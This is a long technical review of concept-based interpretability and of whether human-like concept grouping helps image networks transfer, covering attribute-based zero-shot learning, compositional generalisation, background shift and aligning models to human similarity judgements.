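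How easy an explanation is to understand also depends on how many concepts it contains. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2023) tested explanations of different lengths on people and concluded that 32 concepts is about the most that people find useful, while some methods used hundreds or thousands. Steerling can have 160 concepts active for a single word. Showing only the 32 largest contributions would leave out 80% of the total if all 160 contributed equally, and less if a few dominate.

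Grouping might ease this problem. Someone could look first at the three birds in a scene, then at the colour and shape of the one that matters, instead of reading all the features at once. None of these experiments tested this. Their explanations were mostly flat lists of features or matched image parts, so the experiments are evidence about naming features, not about Chang's full scheme of concepts, instances and attributes.

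### Can people correct it better?

Bottlenecks respond well to corrections in many experiments, but a program usually makes these corrections using the dataset's own labels. Real people can be unsure whether a bird in poor light is red. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), Collins and colleagues found that models trained on definite labels can struggle with uncertain corrections, and that training on uncertain labels helped. The usual tests therefore measure what a perfectly informed user could achieve, which may be more than an ordinary user can.

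Correcting a language model can also have side effects. Madsen and colleagues tried to suppress a concept for academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its contribution to the score of every possible word. This made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. If the concept contributes 2 to the score for "publisher" and −1 to the score for "problem", removing it lowers the first score by 2 but raises the second by 1. A user who knew the concept's name would have had no reason to expect this side effect. The team solved it by subtracting only positive contributions.

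Editing a concept is not always better than asking for it in words, as the lower quality of Steerling's steered text showed. The most practical result so far comes from Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), an initial test on prompts about subjects such as weapons and self-harm. The base model gave harmful answers to 80% of them. Changing its concepts while it was running reduced this to 29%, a larger improvement than Guide Labs got by training a Llama model on 10,000 corrected examples. The comparison is rough because the two methods were applied to different models. The prompts were all harmful, so the test didn't measure how often the same changes would spoil answers to harmless ones.

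Guide Labs changed the model's concept activations in two ways, and only the first depends on understanding the concepts. The first is to find the concepts active in a harmful answer and suppress them. The second is to copy the whole pattern of concept activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that" and impose it on the model, which a person could do without reading any of the concept labels.

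## The argument that grouped features transfer better

Grouped features might help a network apply what it has learned to something new, even if nobody reads their labels. This is the other main benefit Chang expected. The education literature Chang drew on distinguishes "low-road" transfer between similar tasks from "high-road" transfer between dissimilar ones, which requires very general concepts.

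"Transfer" covers at least four different abilities, and a network may have one without the others. The argument for grouping depends on a different premise for each ability.

| Kind of transfer | Example | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen classes | Recognising a zebra without having trained on any pictures of zebras | Attribute detectors trained on other animals also work on zebras |
| New combinations | Recognising a blue cardinal after seeing red cardinals and blue jays | The network handles colour in the same way for every species |
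| Changed surroundings | Recognising a cardinal on a beach after seeing cardinals only in forests | The features tied to the bird don't depend on the background |
| New tasks | Learning to tell a bird's age from a few examples, after learning species | The groups that helped with the old task also matter for the new one |

All four versions share a further premise, that ordinary training does worse.

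### Recognising a zebra from a description

The idea of recognising unseen classes by their attributes predates Chang's proposal. *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) addresses the problem that labelled pictures exist for very few of the world's tens of thousands of kinds of object. The method needs a table that lists the attributes of every animal, including the unseen ones. A program trains one classifier per attribute on pictures of the familiar animals. For a new picture, each classifier gives a probability for its attribute, and the program multiplies the probabilities that match each unseen animal's row in the table.

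Suppose the classifiers give a picture 0.9 for stripes, 0.8 for four legs and 0.1 for swimming. If an animal lacks an attribute, the program uses 1 minus the probability.

| | Stripes | Four legs | Swims | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes: 0.9 | yes: 0.8 | no: 0.9 | 0.648 |
| Dolphin | no: 0.1 | no: 0.2 | yes: 0.1 | 0.002 |

The program answers "zebra", although no classifier has ever trained on one. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, give the full rule, which picks the class c with the highest value of

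Πₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

Here aₘᶜ is the value of attribute m for class c, and x is the picture. The denominator is how common that value is among the training classes, so having four legs counts for less if most training animals do. The simple product gives the same ranking if all values are equally common.

The table takes little work to make because people describe each kind of animal once instead of describing every picture. ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009) documents the data set that Lampert's team released, which has 30,475 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and uses 85 attributes. The table needs 4,250 entries, whereas labelling every picture would take about 2.6 million. The entries came from an earlier psychological study. In *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2013) tested the method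 on two more data sets and again found that it could sort pictures into classes it had no training pictures for.

The original system chose correctly among ten unseen animals 41.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Xian's team repeated the test with features from a modern image network and got 57.1%. However, that network had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 1,000 classes included six of the ten animals, such as the leopard and the giant panda. With ten animals that were not in ImageNet, accuracy fell to 44.1%. Some of the drop may be because the new animals were harder to recognise, but the researchers also noticed that every method did better on the classes that were in ImageNet.

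In a more realistic test that also allows familiar animals as answers, the attribute method recognised 88.7% of pictures of familiar animals and 0.0% of pictures of unseen ones. To see how this can happen, suppose the stripes classifier in the example has trained mostly on tigers and gives a zebra only 0.3. The zebra's product falls to 0.216, still well above the dolphin's 0.014. But if horses are a familiar class, their row (no stripes, four legs, doesn't swim) scores 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504, and the program answers "horse".

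*Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014) argues that the approach would work if networks could predict attributes perfectly, but that in practice it did worse than other forms of transfer. The remedy it proposes is to take each detector's known errors into account when training the classifier for a new class. Other methods stopped treating attributes separately. One of them, ALE, scores a picture x against a class y by

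F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

where θ(x) holds the picture's features, φ(y) is the class's row of attributes and W is a grid of learned weights. Training rewards ALE for ranking the right class highest, whether or not it gets each attribute right. Xian and colleagues found that it recognised 59.9% of the unseen animals when only those were allowed as answers, and 16.8% when familiar ones were allowed too. So the table of attributes did help with unseen classes, but dedicating a separate detector to each attribute, which is closest to what Chang proposed, worked less well than learning the whole match at once.

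Models trained on pictures and captions then removed most of the practical advantage of attributes. To recognise a zebra, CLIP compares the picture's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a zebra", without needing a table of attributes. Radford and colleagues, who introduced CLIP in 2021, reported 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes without using any of its roughly 1.28 million labelled training pictures, which matched a well-known network trained on them. But CLIP's 400 million captioned pictures surely included many zebras, so zebras are not an unseen class for CLIP by the standard Xian's team applied to ImageNet. Describing attributes may still help with something that hardly appears in captions, such as a newly discovered species.

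### A blue cardinal

If a network has separate features for colour and species, it should recognise a blue cardinal after learning about red cardinals and blue jays. Montero and colleagues tested this idea in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021). They trained variational autoencoders on pictures of simple shapes, left out some combinations of factors, and tested whether the models could reconstruct pictures with those combinations. The models could do so when only a very specific combination was missing. They failed when a whole range of combinations was missing, such as every picture with a square on the right-hand side, and the more disentangled models did no better than the others.

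The researchers also gave a decoder the true value of every factor, which is perfect disentanglement, and it still failed. A small calculation shows why separate inputs aren't enough. Suppose a decoder must produce one number for each combination of two shapes and two positions, and is trained on three of the four combinations.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 3 | 4 |
| Square | 1 | ? |

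Let s be 1 for a square and 0 otherwise, and let r be 1 for the right side and 0 otherwise. The formula 3 − 2s + r + k·s·r fits the three known training entries for any value of k, and predicts 2 + k for the missing one. If the decoder treats shape and position independently, k is 0 and the answer is 2. The premise for new combinations must therefore cover the whole network, because the later layers also have to process each attribute independently.

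Other results are more favourable. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2021), Dittadi and colleagues used about a million simulated pictures of a robot arm, along with photographs of the real one, and found that more disentangled representations predicted better performance on tasks outside the training conditions. This result may differ from Montero's because the models had different tasks, and reading an object's position from a vector is easier than drawing an unfamiliar picture.

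In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2022), Dittadi and colleagues tested models that give each object its own slot. The models generally still worked well when one object in a scene had an unfamiliar colour, texture or shape. When a change affected the whole scene, as cropping does, the results varied widely between models. These results fit the idea that slots keep an unfamiliar object from affecting the other objects' features. But they bear only indirectly on the blue cardinal, which is a new combination of known values, because an unfamiliar colour is itself a new value.

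None of these studies shows that a designer has to build the separation in. Two papers from 2025 tested whether ordinary networks learn to combine concepts if they simply get larger or see more data. In *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug found that they do, provided that the training data cover enough of the possible tasks. When a network succeeded, a linear probe could identify a task's components from the network's activations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh reached a more cautious conclusion in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They varied the number of pictures and the number of different combinations separately, and found that only the number of combinations mattered. For example, more photographs of red cardinals and blue jays would do little to help a network recognise blue cardinals.

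The two papers are easy to reconcile because coverage of the combinations is the important condition in both. Uselis and colleagues also explain why coverage helps. As the number of combinations grows, the network comes to represent each picture approximately as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Ten colours and ten shapes give 100 combinations, but if the sums are exact, as few as 19 combinations determine the representations of all 100, as long as those 19 connect all the colours and shapes. Pretrained DINO and CLIP models did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

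The scale objection to concept-driven training is that a large enough network with varied enough data may learn the useful structure by itself. On this view, the structure still matters, because the networks that generalised were those with separable concepts, but nobody needs to specify the concepts in advance. The objection's weakness is that it depends on varied data. Some combinations of attributes are rare in any collection of pictures, and a designer who knows that colour and species are different attributes could in principle make up for that.

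### A cardinal on the beach

A network that has only seen cardinals in forests may learn to recognise the forest rather than the bird. In their 2020 paper, Koh and colleagues tested whether a concept bottleneck reduces this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with a different type of scene for each species, then reassigned the scenes for the test. Robins, for example, might all appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test. The bottlenecks misidentified about half of the birds, compared with more than 60% for an ordinary network. On the original photographs, the best bottleneck and the ordinary network each misidentified roughly a fifth.

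This is probably because different species share concepts. In the training pictures, the scene matches the species, so a network could use it to predict whether the bird is red. But the network would have to learn which of 200 types of scene go with red species. The bird's colour is easier to learn because it is a single clue that works for all of them. The error rate was still high, which shows that the bottlenecks still relied heavily on the background. Labelling a concept guarantees only that its score fits the training pictures, and a score based on the background can also fit them.

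Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, tested a larger change, between styles of picture such as drawings and photographs. The network had many labelled examples in one style and a few in the other. It learned its own concepts without being given a list. There were as many concepts as classes, each represented by one number, and the researchers interpreted them afterwards by looking at typical pictures.

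They added two further kinds of training to keep the concepts consistent. The first computes a prototype for each class by taking a weighted average of the class's concept scores in both styles, then pulls the scores of individual pictures towards that prototype. If a concept averages 0.8 for clocks in photographs and 0.4 for clocks in drawings, the prototype's score for that concept is 0.6 with equal weights. The second is contrastive learning on altered copies of the pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the new style for five of the 27 pairs of styles.

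| Training style and test style | Ordinary network | Concepts alone | With prototypes | With prototypes and contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art, clip art | 54.0 | 52.5 | 55.2 | 58.7 |
| Product pictures, art | 63.5 | 63.5 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 3D models, photographs | 49.4 | 49.2 | 49.5 | 53.4 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers | 16 | 11 | 23 | 23 |
| Handwritten digits (USPS), handwritten digits (MNIST) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |

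The full system beat the ordinary network on 21 of the 27 pairs, by up to 7 percentage points, and did worse on five. But the version with concepts alone never beat the ordinary network, matching it on 12 pairs and doing worse on 15. The gains therefore came from the additional training, and Sinha and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary network with the same additions. Prototypes and contrastive learning can be applied to any vector of features, so they might have helped just as much without a concept layer. The experiment supports training a network to represent a clock the same way across styles, but it is weak evidence that concepts are needed for this.

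### Teaching models which things are alike

The most thorough evidence on new tasks comes from *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They noticed that image models often represent close similarities well, such as those between breeds of dog, but miss broader ones, such as the fact that a dog and a fish are both animals despite looking very different. They therefore adjusted several existing models so that the distances between their vectors fitted people's judgements at several levels of generality.

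The judgements came from THINGS, a collection in which 12,340 people gave 4.7 million answers about pictures of 1,854 objects. In each trial, a person saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. A program then adjusted the vectors of a "teacher" model to predict these answers. The teacher was SigLIP, a successor to CLIP from Google. Each of its vectors x became

x′ = Wx + b

with the same learned W and b for every picture. The dot product of two new vectors measures how alike the pictures are, and a softmax over the three possible pairs turns these numbers into the probability that people would find each pair the most alike. The program fitted the degree of disagreement between people as well as their choices. It also penalised complicated choices of W, so that pictures that had been close together would mostly stay close. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, where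 guessing gives 33.3% and disagreement between people limits any model to about 66.7%.

Even 4.7 million answers about 1,854 pictures turned out to be too narrow for adjusting a whole network, so the teacher produced more. A program sorted the ImageNet pictures into clusters by the teacher's new vectors and drew 10 million sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied the probabilities for each set, and "student" models trained to match them. The loss for one set is

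Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. Here is an example with a cardinal, an owl and a tomato, leaving out the constants that scale the similarities.

| Pair | Teacher's similarity | p | Student's similarity | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal and owl | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Cardinal and tomato | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Owl and tomato | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

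The student groups the cardinal with the tomato, presumably because both are red, and its loss is 0.42. The loss falls to zero if the student moves the cardinal as close to the owl as the teacher does. A second penalty keeps the student's weights near their original values to preserve what it learned earlier.

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people at three levels. Each set contained three quite different things, three things of one kind, or two things of one kind and one of another. The table gives the percentage of sets on which each model agreed with most people, before and after the adjustment.

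| Model | Three different kinds | Three of one kind | Two of one kind, one of another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on ImageNet labels | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| SigLIP (smaller version) | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| One person compared with the others | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

The models improved most on the broadest comparisons. They could score higher than a typical person because the majority's answer is more predictable than any individual's. Their vectors also changed as expected. Before the adjustment, the classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and afterwards it placed them near other animals.

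### What the adjusted models gained

To test whether the adjusted models had improved at more than predicting people's opinions, Muttenthaler's team froze them and trained simple classifiers on their vectors for other tasks. The data sets ranged from species of birds and flowers to types of place. With a single labelled picture per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. In one of the largest gains, DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising pet breeds.

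BREEDS, another set of tests, falls between testing on unseen classes and testing in changed surroundings. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. Every type of model improved on all four BREEDS tests. This result follows most directly from a better hierarchy, because a model that places all dogs close together has an obvious advantage.

The adjustment also helped with ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. The average gain was 5.6 percentage points and the largest was 9.5. Gains were smaller on noisy or blurred pictures and on drawings and sculptures, where the SigLIP models got slightly worse. If a picture is too blurred to show a lizard, knowing that lizards are animals doesn't help much in classifying it.

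These are the best results for any method that tries to give a network human-like categories, but they support Chang's proposal only in part. The adjustment moves whole vectors to group similar things. It doesn't assign any feature to a concept, separate colour from shape, or record which bird is red. The models group things better, but their features are as ungrouped as before. The researchers point out that the hierarchy appeared in models that have no explicit hierarchical structure and weren't trained on an explicit hierarchy.

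### Grouping or extra information?

An adjusted model has also received more information than the original, from the people who judged the pictures and from the teacher. Information from either source could explain better transfer, even if the hierarchy contributed nothing. The researchers ran several controls that partly separate these explanations.

In the most important control, they skipped the human judgements and trained the students to copy the original SigLIP teacher. Most of the improvement in learning from one example remained, and they conclude that it was "in large part due to the teacher model and our distillation method". The teacher adjusted with human judgements still gave better results in 80 of 110 combinations of model and data set, by a small but statistically significant margin. Human judgements mattered much more for agreement with people. On sets of three different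 kinds of thing, DINOv2 scored 57.4% before learning from either teacher, 68.6% after learning from the adjusted one and 49.4% after learning from the original.

Training students directly on the human answers from THINGS in most cases lowered their accuracy on ImageNet with one example per class below its original level. Students trained on random sets of three pictures did consistently worse than students trained on sets of two related pictures and one unrelated one. Finding the related pictures by clustering worked about as well as using ImageNet's labels. This is some evidence for grouping, since the random sets also came with a teacher's answers and differed only in the choice of pictures.

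Results on BREEDS may depend more on the human contribution. Even the teacher improved on the four BREEDS tests after training on the sets it had labelled, and some students overtook it on one of them. A student that only copied the teacher's knowledge would be unlikely to overtake it. Muttenthaler's team calls this suggestive evidence.

For networks that tie features to named concepts, the comparison would need four versions of the same network, all the same size and using the same pictures.

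| Version | Concept labels | Where the labels act |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | nowhere |
| B | correct | on extra outputs beside the main prediction |
| C | correct | on features that the main prediction has to use |
| D | shuffled between concepts | on features that the main prediction has to use |

The difference between A and B measures the value of the extra labels. B and C have the same labels, so comparing them measures the value of tying features to concepts. D has equally tidy but meaningless groups, for example one that puts cardinals with fire engines and owls with teapots. If D transferred better than A, some of the benefit would come from the constraint itself and not from human concepts. All four versions would need to be tested on all four kinds of transfer, because C could do better than B on changed backgrounds but worse on new tasks.

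In Koh's test with swapped backgrounds, the bottleneck had 112 attributes to learn from, while the ordinary network had only the species names. The researchers had simplified the attributes so that every bird of a species had the same ones. If most crows in the collection had black wings, for example, all crows got that label. The additional information was therefore a table of each species' attributes, like Lampert's, which takes little work to produce. An ordinary network might still benefit from that table, and version B would show how much.

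### Features that transfer anyway

Chang's 2018 claim that features don't transfer was doubtful even then, since engineers routinely reused networks trained on ImageNet for other tasks. DINOv3's frozen features contradict it, and the general-purpose models of 2026 are much stronger counterexamples. A single model can write software, translate, and answer questions about photographs, which is high-road transfer by any reasonable definition. These models learned mainly through data-driven training, and nobody assigned their features to concepts.

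A defender of Chang could reply that such models transfer well because they have learned concepts implicitly, as Chang wrote of language models in 2023. The studies of new combinations give this reply some support. But accepting it means giving up the original conclusion, because if ordinary training produces concepts, no special training is needed. The reply would also be untestable if every feature that transfers counted as a concept, since no experiment could then show that transfer doesn't need concepts.

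Muttenthaler's experiments also show how much ordinary training contributes. The team trained one model from random weights using only the teacher's 10 million sets. It did about as well as the others on two of the BREEDS tests, but with one example per class it reached only 27% on ImageNet, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. Learning which things belong together was enough for broad categories but fell far short for fine distinctions. On ImageNet-A, an ordinary classifier scored 11.3%, one with the team's adjustment scored 15.2%, and one that started from CLIP scored 50.0%. Changing what the model first learned from made about ten times as much difference as adding the human hierarchy.

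Size alone didn't produce the hierarchy, however. Among classifiers trained on ImageNet, the smallest matched people's judgements on 40.1% of the broadest comparisons and the largest on 35.5%. Learning to tell 1,000 classes apart doesn't specifically require a network of any size to group dogs and fish together as animals. The adjustment also helped the larger classifiers more. With ten examples per class, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points for the small model, 6.3 for the medium one and 8.3 for the large one.

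More varied training seems to make a larger difference. Without any adjustment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, agreed with the majority on 61.3% of the broadest comparisons. This is lower than the adjusted models' rate, but almost exactly the rate at which one person agrees with the others. Stronger models also gained less from the adjustment. SigLIP 2, an improved version of SigLIP, still benefited in most of the tests with few examples, but on the robustness tests the adjustment made little difference or made results worse. If that pattern continues, human hierarchies will help most where training data are narrow, and may do little to improve how well the largest models transfer.
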